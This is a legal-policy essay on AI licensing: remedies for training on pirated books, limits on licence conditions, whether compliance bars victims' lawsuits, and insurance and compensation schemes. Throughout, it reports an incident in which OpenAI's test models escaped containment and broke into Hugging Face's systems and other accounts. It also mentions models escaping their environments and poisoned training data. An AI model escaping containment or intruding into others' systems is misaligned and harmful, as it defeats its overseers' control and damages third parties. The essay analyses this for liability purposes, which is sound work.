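Developers face more legal risk from how they obtain books than from training on them. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* argues that the 2025 rulings do not broadly protect a company that acquires or keeps data unlawfully. If a licensing authority banned all training on copyrighted work without permission, it would settle a question the courts have left open. It could avoid this by instead requiring developers to obtain copies lawfully and record their sources.

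### When a court finds that a developer used pirated books

Suppose a licensed developer copied 500,000 books from a pirate site and trained a model on them. Buying the books would have cost relatively little but delayed the model by six months. The model brings in $2 billion a year, so releasing it six months earlier gained the developer $1 billion in sales. The developer had expected a 50% chance of being caught. A court finds that it infringed copyright and awards $3,000 a book, or $1.5 billion, which is about what Anthropic paid.

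If a court awards only damages, the authors receive money and the developer keeps its model. But when the developer copied the books, its expected cost was only half of $1.5 billion, or $750 million. That is less than the $1 billion gain, so a developer that cared only about money would do it again. Courts could change this by awarding more. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work, so the total could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion, which makes it hard for either side to predict the result of a trial.

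The licence could require the developer to record where it got each book and let inspectors see the records. Copying would become unprofitable if this raised the chance of being caught above two-thirds. At 80%, the expected damages would be $1.2 billion. The developer could falsify the records, but an authority can prove that a record is missing or false without ruling on fair use. The records would also help authors discover whether the developer had used their work. China's 2024 standard recommended answering outsiders' questions about such use, but the 2025 version's section on intellectual property omits this.

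A three-month suspension would take the model off the market and cost the developer $500 million in sales. With a 50% chance of being caught, the expected cost of the damages and suspension would be $1 billion, so any longer suspension would deter the copying. But authors gain nothing from a suspension, and customers who did nothing wrong lose a service. Suspension makes more sense as a way to end an ongoing breach, for example if the developer refuses to produce its records or keeps using the pirate site.

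**Deletion.** Anthropic agreed in its settlement to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. That remedy is proportionate because nobody else depends on those files. Deleting the model would be far more drastic. If retraining it on lawful books cost $1 billion and took four months, the developer would lose nearly $1.7 billion, more than the damages. If the pirated books made up 1% of the training data, deletion would also discard what the model had learned from the other 99%.

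It is unclear whether copyright law allows a court to order that an AI model be destroyed. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but a model may not be a copy of the books it was trained on. In November 2025, the English High Court held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

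Privacy law has a precedent for making a company delete its models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission and had to delete face recognition models built with its users' pictures. The harm came partly from the models' ability to recognise faces. ControlAI would likewise let a regulator delete systems with prohibited abilities, such as escaping their assigned environment. Training on pirated books does not make a model dangerous in this way. Deletion might still be justified if the model kept reproducing whole books and no filter could stop it.

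Damages, destruction of the pirated files and a licence condition requiring the developer to keep records would therefore deal with most cases. The authority should consider suspending the licence only if the developer obstructs the authority or continues the breach, and should leave it to a court to decide whether a model must be deleted.

### Limits on conditions

A condition should serve the purpose of the licence. The US Supreme Court has applied this principle to building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple replace their beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their beach. The Court rejected the condition because it did nothing to address the officials' stated concern that a bigger house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The decision rests on the constitutional protection of property and does not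 govern licences in general, but Congress could write the same test into an AI statute. A safety licence could not then require a developer to sell its models to the armed forces, because that would not make the models safer.

A duty to comply with copyright law could also be invalid if the licence's only purpose were to prevent catastrophes. A legislature that wanted to use the licence to protect authors would have to say so. But a duty to keep records of data sources could be valid even in a licence limited to safety, because the records also help inspectors find dangerous material, such as research on making viruses more infectious or data that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

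The burden should also be proportionate to the risk. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), another building case, requires "rough proportionality" between what officials demand and the effects of the project. A duty to trace every item of training data might cost a frontier developer little of its budget but bankrupt a university laboratory. An authority could ask the laboratory to trace only a sample instead. Proportionality is also a reason to end a condition once it is no longer useful, for example when a better test replaces an old one.

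Licence conditions should not control lawful speech. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not make health organisations adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. The argument against such conditions is stronger for a required licence, because a developer can't operate without one, while an organisation can survive without a grant. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not use their power over regulated companies to coerce them into suppressing other people's views. A condition requiring developers to uphold official political values, as China imposes, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

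Reporting duties can also violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the companies would have had to take positions on controversial subjects. A licence that required a developer to report its security test results would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that required it to explain which political opinions its model treats as extreme.

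## Whether people harmed by a licensed company can still sue

A licence is an arrangement between a company and the state, and a person whose health or property the company damages never agreed to it. If that person sues, the company may answer that officials had approved what it was doing. The court must then decide whether that approval took away any of the victim's rights. Legislatures can settle this question with one sentence in the licensing law, but they often leave it out.

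### Three possible effects of a licence

A licence could affect a victim's claim in one of three ways:

- **Full immunity.** The victim can't recover damages for harm that the company caused while it was complying with its licence. Michigan had a similar rule for medicines from 1996, when it barred most lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved. The state repealed the rule in 2023.
- **Evidence of due care.** The company can tell the court that it met its conditions, and the judge or jury decides how much that counts. This is the usual American rule in negligence cases. Texas goes further for products that meet a mandatory federal safety standard. Its courts presume that the manufacturer is not liable unless the victim shows, for example, that the standard was inadequate.
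- **No effect.** The court applies the ordinary law as if the company had no licence. Compliance is also usually irrelevant under strict liability, because a careful company has to pay too.

Suppose a licence requires a developer to check its test logs once a week, and a model escapes on Tuesday and damages a hospital's computers until the next check on Friday. If compliance gives full immunity, the hospital has no claim. If compliance is only evidence, the developer can point to the weekly rule, but the hospital can argue that anyone testing a model's hacking ability should check every hour. If the licence has no effect, the court considers only what a reasonable developer would have done.

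Breaching a licence condition can count against a company in court more than complying with it counts in the company's favour. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, but do not treat compliance as proof of care, because they regard such laws as minimum standards.

### Permits and neighbours in England

English courts have mostly dealt with this question in nuisance cases, in which people complain that smells, noise or pollution spoil the use of their land. A company has its strongest defence when Parliament itself authorised the activity. In *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining Ltd* (1981), villagers in Wales complained about a refinery that Gulf had built under an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that authority to build the refinery included authority to run it, so the neighbours could not sue over any nuisance that a refinery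 on that site would inevitably cause.

Gulf still had to prove that the nuisance was inevitable. Lord Wilberforce added that a company with this kind of immunity must act "with all reasonable regard and care" for other people's interests. So the Act did not protect Gulf if a better-run refinery would have smelled less.

A permit from an official body gives much less protection. *Barr & Ors v Biffa Waste Services Ltd* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a waste tip in Hertfordshire that Biffa ran under a detailed permit from the Environment Agency. In July 2004 Biffa began tipping waste already sorted at other sites, which was more rotten by the time it arrived. Complaints about the smell began within a week and continued on and off for five years, and 152 households sued.

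Biffa argued that making it pay would be unfair if it had met all the terms of its permit. The trial judge agreed that a company following such a detailed permit without negligence was using its land reasonably. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Carnwath saw no basis for using a system of regulation "to cut down private law rights" unless Parliament had authorised the nuisance, expressly or by necessary implication. The residents did not have to prove that Biffa had been careless or had broken its permit.

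The UK Supreme Court (2014) approved this reasoning in *Coventry v Lawrence*, a case about noise from motor racing at a stadium and track in Suffolk. It held that planning permission normally gives no defence to a nuisance claim. Lord Neuberger explained that planning officials weigh many public interests and are entitled to assume that neighbours can still go to court to protect their rights. If judges then deferred to the officials, nobody would have decided whether the neighbours should bear the noise. An AI licensing authority might similarly approve a model because it benefits the whole country, without deciding who should pay if the model damaged a hospital's computers.

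Lord Neuberger also thought it wrong in principle for officials to remove a neighbour's claim without compensation when planning law did not allow them to. He contrasted this with aviation, where Parliament has barred some nuisance claims over aircraft, but a separate law compensates certain neighbours for noise when land is developed as an aerodrome.

Planning permission can still be useful evidence. If officials allow noise from 8.30 in the morning and a neighbour wants silence until 9.30, the court may take the officials' view as a starting point. If an activity benefits the public, a court may also award damages instead of an injunction, which is an order to stop. A court might therefore let a licensed AI developer continue its work but make it pay the people it harms.

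In *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that the water legislation did not bar a canal owner from suing a sewerage company for discharging foul water into the canal. The discharges happened whenever the company's system overflowed, and it could have prevented them by investing in better equipment. The court said that anyone who claims a statute removed a right to sue must show express words or necessary implication, which it called "a high hurdle".

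An AI licence would resemble Biffa's permit much more than Gulf's Act. Even if Parliament passed an Act allowing a developer to test hacking models at a particular site, an escape would not be inevitable, because the developer could disconnect the site from the internet. Judges have differed on how much a company must spend before it can call harm inevitable. In Gulf's case, Lord Edmund-Davies said expense did not matter, but in 2024 the Supreme Court quoted an older test that takes expense into account.

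Nuisance law protects rights in land, so if an AI model attacked a company's computers, the company would usually need another kind of claim. But the rule that a statute must use clear words to take away private rights is a general one, so it also protects rights outside nuisance law.

### Federal approval and lawsuits in the United States

American victims face an extra difficulty because most rights to sue for injury come from state law, while an AI licence would probably come from a federal agency. If Congress has pre-empted the state law, a claim under it fails no matter how careless the company was.

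*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned an Oklahoma plant that made nuclear fuel under a federal licence. In 1974 plutonium from the plant contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, and her home. She died the same month in an unrelated car accident, and her father sued. Kerr-McGee submitted in evidence a federal report on the incident, which found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury also heard evidence of more serious breaches, and it awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

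An appeals court overturned most of the compensation because it fell under the state's scheme for injured workers. It also held that federal law barred the punitive damages, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. States may not regulate the safety of nuclear plants, but the majority found that Congress had expected people with radiation injuries to keep their claims under state law.

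Kerr-McGee also argued that large awards would frustrate the federal aim of encouraging nuclear power. The majority replied that Congress did not want to promote the industry by leaving injured people without an adequate remedy. An AI developer could similarly argue that large awards would frustrate the national aim of leading the world in AI. *Silkwood* would be a good answer unless Congress had provided otherwise in the AI law.

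The Supreme Court also allowed a claim in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a dangerous method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. The Court held six to three that Levine could sue the manufacturer for an inadequate warning. Under federal rules, the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

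A year earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had reached the opposite result for a medical device. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters burst in his artery during heart surgery. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the FDA's approval of the catheter barred claims such as negligent design and strict liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* Congress had forbidden states to impose requirements on devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court treated the duties that a lawsuit enforces as requirements. It still allowed "parallel" claims, in which the victim alleges that the company broke the federal rules, but declined to decide whether Riegel had made any.

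The Court extended this approach to pesticides in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026. John Durnell said Monsanto should have warned users that its weedkiller Roundup could cause cancer. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that he could not sue on that ground, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The majority called the agency's decision a federal requirement that states can't alter, even through "state tort suits", as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2026). The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to affect other products governed by statutes with similar clauses, including cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

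| Case | What officials had approved | Did a clause bar different state requirements? | Could the company do more without permission? | Did the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silkwood* | Handling of plutonium | No | Yes, it could exceed the safety rules | Yes |
| *Wyeth* | A drug and its label | No | Yes, it could strengthen the warning | Yes |
| *Riegel* | A device and its design | Yes | No, if the change affected safety | No |
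| *Durnell* | A pesticide label | Yes, for labels and packaging | No, it needed approval for a new warning | No |

The clause made the biggest difference, but the thoroughness of the official review mattered too. In a 1996 case about a pacemaker, the Supreme Court let claims proceed despite the same clause that later barred Riegel's. The FDA had only checked that the pacemaker was similar to one already on sale. Such checks took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 hours for a full review of a device like Riegel's catheter. An AI developer that had only registered, or had submitted a model for a test it did not have to pass, would therefore have a weak argument that officials had set its safety requirements.

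### State law under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state law. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, no state could adopt or enforce a law, order "or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them
- audits and verification by outsiders
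- reports of safety incidents to the government

According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the main targets are recent frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the people who use AI, protect children and control their own governments' use of AI.

The list of laws that survive does not mention lawsuits for injury or property damage, but most of these should survive. A claim that a developer failed to contain a model isn't about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Negligence is also a general rule that applies to shopkeepers and drivers as much as to AI developers. A state could probably even make frontier developers strictly liable for the damage their models cause, because such a law would fall outside the three areas even though it targets AI developers.

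Developers' lawyers would look for claims that fall within the preemption clause. After *Riegel* and *Durnell*, they could argue that "other requirement" includes the duties on which a lawsuit is based. A victim who says that a developer should have published a dangerous test result is asking for disclosure, and one who says that it should have hired a better auditor is asking for outside verification. The victim could reply that the duty to take reasonable care is not "new" and does not target AI developers. That seems the better reading, but a victim might have to spend years in court to establish it.

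A saving clause might not be enough to preserve lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though the relevant car safety law expressly preserved common-law liability. The Court did so because federal officials had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. A developer could make the same argument if the new Under Secretary deliberately allowed several ways of containing a model and a jury found one of them negligent.

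ARI has proposed principles that would address both problems. Under these principles, federal AI law would not displace state claims for damages, whether based on statutes or court decisions, it would not displace state law "by implication", and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. If Congress put these principles into the FRONTIER Act, a developer would find it much harder to use the words "other requirement" or a case like *Geier* against a victim.

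The bill would license only verifiers, and its provisions on independent verification would give immunity to no one else. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier for losses caused when a catastrophic risk materialises from a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier took a bribe to approve a model that then destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the property's owners could sue the developer but not the verifier.

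Some protection is sensible because a verifier might earn a few million dollars from a developer and could not pay for a disaster costing billions, so few organisations might take the job without it. But Congress could limit how much a verifier has to pay and still let victims of property damage sue over a bribe. The immunity is also odd because a verifier that carelessly overlooked a flaw could be sued over a $10 million accident but not a $2 billion one.

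### Safe harbours for developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated requirements. American proposals differ mainly in whose claims they would remove.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, covers AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would have to publish technical information about its model and explain the tool's limits to the professionals. In return, their clients generally could not sue the developer over the tool's errors unless the developer had acted recklessly or worse. The bill relies on the professional to check the tool's work, and a patient could still sue the doctor. It would not change whether a stranger could sue after a model attacked their computers.

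*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 plan for competing private regulators, would protect certified developers from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. A hospital attacked by a criminal who used a certified model could sue only the criminal, who might be abroad or have no money. Many third parties would lose their claims against developers, although a developer could still be liable for its own accidents.

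An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. Whether an injured third party received any compensation could therefore have depended on that certificate.

ARI argues that compliance with federal AI rules should not by itself create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. A developer could still show a jury that it had followed the rules. A presumption is stronger than ordinary evidence, but its strength depends on what the victim must prove to overcome it. The victim has a reasonable chance if they need only prove that the standard was inadequate, but may have almost none if they must prove that the developer deceived officials.

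### The case for protecting companies that comply

The best argument for a shield is that a company should be able to know in advance what the law requires. A developer that has spent months satisfying an expert authority may still face juries in 50 states, each with its own view of what the developer should have done. A jury also sees the person a product injured but not the many people it helped. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority described how Congress came to regulate medical devices after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and many people concluded that the courts alone could not manage the risks of dangerous devices.

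Giving developers immunity from lawsuits if they meet their licence conditions can also encourage compliance. Suppose meeting the conditions costs a developer $300 million, and breaking them carries a 20% chance of a $500 million fine. The developer is strictly liable for accidents and expects to pay $250 million in damages if it breaks the conditions, or $150 million if it meets them. Breaking them then costs $350 million on average and meeting them costs $450 million, so a developer that cared only about money would break them. With immunity, meeting the conditions would cost only $300 million, and the developer would comply.

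However, that reward would leave victims to bear the remaining $150 million of harm themselves. It would also remove the developer's reason to do anything that the licence did not require. If a further $20 million precaution would halve the remaining harm, a liable developer would take it to save $75 million in damages, but an immune developer would save nothing. This is a serious problem in AI, where new dangers can appear after officials have written the conditions. The authority could get the same compliance without limiting victims' rights by raising the fine to just over $1 billion.

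The desire for a single national standard is a better reason to limit some claims. If the authority orders a developer to use a particular safeguard, or forbids it to change a model without approval, a court should not hold the developer liable for obeying. Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* notes that Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any change that affected its catheter's safety. Most AI licence conditions would leave a developer free to do more than the minimum, as Wyeth was free to strengthen the warning on its label. Compliance with these conditions should count as evidence of care, and as stronger evidence when officials examined the specific danger that caused the harm.

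Treating compliance as evidence also leaves both sides unsure how a case will end, which is expensive for victims as well as companies. In Biffa's case, the residents and the company each spent about £3 million on the litigation, although the 30 lead claimants could expect only a few tens of thousands of pounds between them. Specific licence conditions would help both sides by leaving them less to argue about.

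### Hugging Face's claim under each rule

No licensing law applied to OpenAI's tests in July 2026, so Hugging Face's rights after the break-in depend on ordinary law. Suppose OpenAI had held a licence that covered internal tests and required it to contain its models.

| Effect of the licence | If OpenAI had met every condition | If OpenAI had broken the containment condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity for compliance | Hugging Face bears its own costs | Hugging Face can sue, but may first have to prove the breach |
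| Evidence of due care | Hugging Face can sue, but OpenAI has a stronger defence | Hugging Face can use the breach as evidence of negligence |
| No effect | The court decides whether OpenAI took reasonable care | The court decides the same question, and the facts behind the breach still matter |

Immunity would therefore depend heavily on how officials had worded the condition. If it required OpenAI to prevent any escape, the break-in would prove a breach. If it required only "reasonable containment measures", Hugging Face would have to show what was wrong with the measures, and OpenAI would hold most of the records. A law that gave immunity for all licensed activity, even when the company broke its conditions, would defeat Hugging Face's claim under either wording.

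If complying with a licence counted only as evidence, OpenAI could show that officials had approved its test plan. Hugging Face could respond by pointing to later events, especially the monitoring alert on 27 June. The officials approved the plan in May, so they could not have judged how OpenAI would respond to that alert, and their approval should count for little on that point.

Evidence of compliance could still discourage Hugging Face from suing. Neither company has said what the repairs cost. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million and a lawsuit would cost it $3 million, a 60% chance of winning would give it an average gain of $3 million from suing. If OpenAI's licence reduced that chance to 25%, Hugging Face would lose $500,000 on average. For a smaller victim, such as the owner of one of the other accounts that the models entered, even a slight advantage for OpenAI could deter a lawsuit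 as effectively as immunity.

A licence with no effect on lawsuits would preserve only the rights that Hugging Face already had, and these may be limited. Many American courts do not award negligence damages for financial losses unless there was also an injury or damage to property. A court might or might not treat Hugging Face's repair costs as property damage. To protect companies in this position, a legislature would have to state in the licensing law that they can recover such costs.

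The FRONTIER Act probably would not have prevented Hugging Face from suing over the failed containment. OpenAI would have had a better argument against a claim that it should have warned others about its models' hacking ability, because that claim concerns disclosure. Hugging Face would therefore have been wise to base its case on the failed containment.

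## How a licensing authority can secure compensation and a hearing for third parties

After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and for $100 million in computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by early September, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had little leverage. Even if a licence leaves the right to sue intact, that right is of little use against a company that can't pay or won't release its records. A licensing authority could require developers to secure money in advance to compensate people they might harm. It could also let those people present evidence before it grants a licence and report dangers afterwards.

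### Insurance for rocket launches

US law requires licences for commercial space launches partly to protect public health, public safety and property. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a launch company must have insurance or other funds to cover the "maximum probable loss" from its activity, including claims by third parties for death, injury and property damage.

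The FAA, which licenses launches, calculates the maximum probable loss within 90 days of receiving the necessary information. Its regulations define this as the largest loss officials can reasonably expect. For third parties, officials count any loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. The threshold for government property is one in 100,000, so the rule covers much rarer accidents when bystanders are at risk.

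A company never has to buy more than $500 million of insurance for third-party claims, or the most that insurers worldwide will sell at a reasonable cost, if that is less. Congress set the $500 million limit in 1988. It does not rise automatically with inflation, although the U.S. Code requires the Transportation Secretary to review it every year.

The federal government may pay for losses above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put this layer at $3.1 billion in 2017. Inflation since then would make it about $4 billion. Victims can't count on the money, because Congress must first approve a compensation plan and provide the funds. The launch company is responsible for any loss above the federal layer. As Cackley of the GAO told Congress, the law does not require the company to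 insure that part.

The FAA also controls the terms of the policy. The insurer must still pay if the launch company goes bankrupt, breaks the terms of the policy or stops paying its premiums. The insurer must also pay from the first dollar of loss unless the company has set aside money for the deductible. The company can't reduce or cancel the cover early without the FAA's approval.

An AI law could copy these terms almost word for word, but it should not copy the regulation's definition of property damage, which includes only tangible property. Stolen passwords and corrupted data would not count, so a company like Hugging Face might receive no compensation.

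### The launch rule applied to an AI model

Suppose that in a given year a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 million in losses to third parties, a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $5 billion and a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $200 billion. All three losses meet the launch rule's threshold of one in ten million, so the maximum probable loss is the largest, $200 billion. The cap then reduces the required cover to $500 million.

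The table shows who would pay if Congress added a federal layer of $4 billion for AI, as it has for launches.

| Chance in one year | Loss | Insurer pays | Government pays | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| One in 100,000 | $5 billion | $500 million | $4 billion | $500 million |
| One in ten million | $200 billion | $500 million | $4 billion | $195.5 billion |

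AI has no such federal layer today, so the developer would owe $4.5 billion in the second case and $199.5 billion in the third. If it could not pay in full, the victims would bear the rest.

These probabilities are invented, and an AI authority would struggle to replace them with real ones. Nobody can establish odds of one in ten million by observation alone, because a tester would need about 30 million trials without the event to be 95% confident that it is rarer than that. Rocket engineers have far fewer launches to study, but they can multiply probabilities that they understand better. If a rocket has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure has a one-in-100,000 chance of dropping debris on a crowded building, the combined chance is one in ten million. Even so, the GAO found that one of the FAA's methods could give misleading results for certain launches.

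AI has no comparable chain of calculation. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that an insurer would need an observable feature of a model that predicts the frequency and size of losses. No one has publicly shown that any feature does this. A rocket also follows a planned path for a short time, whereas a model can run in thousands of places for years, and criminals can keep looking for new ways to misuse it.

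Under the launch rule, a small error in estimating a probability can greatly change the maximum probable loss. If officials put the chance of the worst case at one in 11 million, they would no longer count it, and the maximum probable loss would fall from $200 billion to $5 billion. The required cover would still be $500 million because of the cap. An authority that adopted this cap for frontier models could therefore skip most of the calculation and require a fixed sum.

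### The nuclear industry's shared fund

Nuclear operators insure one another against the largest losses. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers had refused to cover nuclear plants at a price that electricity companies could pay. At first the government itself promised to pay some of the losses beyond private insurance, but in 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with contributions from the operators. The system now has these layers:

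1. **Private insurance.** The operator buys $500 million of cover for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The amount is a lifetime limit, so payments for one accident reduce what remains for the next.
2. **The industry's shared fund.** If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to $158.0 million for each of its reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, which could supply $15.0 billion.
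3. **A surcharge.** Operators may owe another 5% on these contributions, or about $7.9 million a reactor.

The first two layers provide $15.5 billion, and the surcharge raises the total to what the NRC describes as "more than $16 billion". The industry owes nothing beyond that, so Congress would have to decide whether to give victims further help.

Third parties get a reliable source of money in exchange for this limit. The first layer more than covered the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A worse accident could exhaust the whole fund. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American system could pay.

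The shared fund also gives operators a reason to watch each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's own inspection body once forced out a company's chief executive by giving the company's board and the NRC the warnings that managers had ignored.

An AI fund would have far fewer contributors. If six frontier developers had to supply $15 billion between them, each would owe up to $2.5 billion after a rival's disaster. That would give them a strong reason to demand better safety from each other. But the disaster might make investors abandon the whole industry just when the developers needed to raise the money. The authority would therefore have to require developers to secure their contributions in advance.

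### What insurers covered in 2026

Ordinary business insurance became a less reliable source of compensation for AI harm in 2026. In January, three exclusions for generative AI took effect, introduced by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Of the two narrower exclusions, one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

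Allen reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers may still choose not to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for instance, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while many older policies do not mention AI. A victim whose claim depends on one of these older policies may have to wait while the company and its insurer argue about the wording.

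Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but Allen puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025. A fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, which insurers can afford less easily than one large claim. In July, while OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

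The shortage of insurance would weaken a licence condition copied from the launch rule, which requires no more insurance than a company can buy at a reasonable cost. If a developer could buy only $300 million of cover at a reasonable cost, the authority could not demand $500 million.

### Trout's plan for compulsory insurance

In a 2024 paper, Trout draws on the nuclear example to propose that developers of frontier AI models be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and that nobody else be liable. A victim would therefore know whom to sue. But if the developer and its insurer ran out of money, the victim could not sue the business that had used the model. Trout suggests that a limit far above $200 billion would not make developers any more careful.

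*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an insurance requirement that would apply to only a few frontier developers and cover only specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more, and the insurer could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout thinks a broader requirement for about $100 million of cover would do much less, because insurers could exclude the worst risks and wait to see what claims arrived.

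The market would probably not supply $2 billion of cover by itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. Insurers would probably not supply much more than $500 million. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threatening to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers do not.

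Those prices show how much uncertainty adds to premiums. In the earlier example, an insurer with a $500 million limit would expect to pay about $105,000 a year in claims. At Trout's rates the premium would be $30 million to $50 million, roughly 300 to 500 times as much. According to the NRC, an operator with a single reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for the same amount of cover. A developer that earns $2 billion a year from a model could afford the AI premium, but a start-up might not be able to.

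Trout also hopes insurers would make developers safer by inspecting them and charging careless ones more. Nuclear insurers have done this well. A study of their premiums in 1981 implied that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned report had put it at once in 20,000 years. A review of accidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate.

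The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. Allen cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and demanded little security from their customers. A single pool or mutual would not face that competition, but it could still miss a danger that nobody had imagined, as insurers did before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

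Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive is unlikely to challenge its parent's judgment about safety. It could still compensate victims if the law protected its reserves from the parent's other creditors, so the objection to captives applies more to preventing harm than to compensating for it. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but completed the research before joining it.

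Allen doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily. Reactors are in known places and an accident happens at one site, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. That is a serious problem for insurers of all those businesses, but less so for Trout's plan, which would insure only the few developers where the fault begins. Defining the insured event would be harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". For example, if a terrorist used a model for one step in making a weapon, the insurer might deny that the model had caused the attack.

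### Compensation funds

A victim can't claim on a developer's insurance without knowing which developer caused the harm. A public fund could pay the victim first and identify the developer later. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund works this way. People normally claim from the polluter first, but they can turn to the fund if nobody can identify the polluter or if the polluter doesn't pay within 90 days. The fund can then try to recover the money from the polluter.

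The fund gets much of its income from a per-barrel oil tax, which is the same for careful and careless companies. Trout argues that such funds do nothing to encourage care and make sense only alongside strict regulation. A licensing authority could provide that regulation, charge developers with poor inspection results more, and recover each payment from the developer responsible. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose models had attacked it. A fund could pay for a victim's urgent repairs during such a search.

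### A hearing before the licence

Third parties may know something that would prevent an accident, which is a reason to offer them a hearing as well as compensation. The Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone to request a hearing if a nuclear licence may affect their interests. Under the long-standing rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency publishes a notice of the application, and outsiders usually have 60 days to ask to intervene. They must show a personal stake, which the NRC has traditionally presumed for people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor. They must also raise at least one specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. An intervenor can then present evidence and appeal against the decision.

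These hearings have sometimes exposed problems. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to let the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois operate, after a local League of Women Voters questioned the quality of its construction. The company had to provide more evidence, including results from a reinspection of its contractors' work. The board approved the licence later that year.

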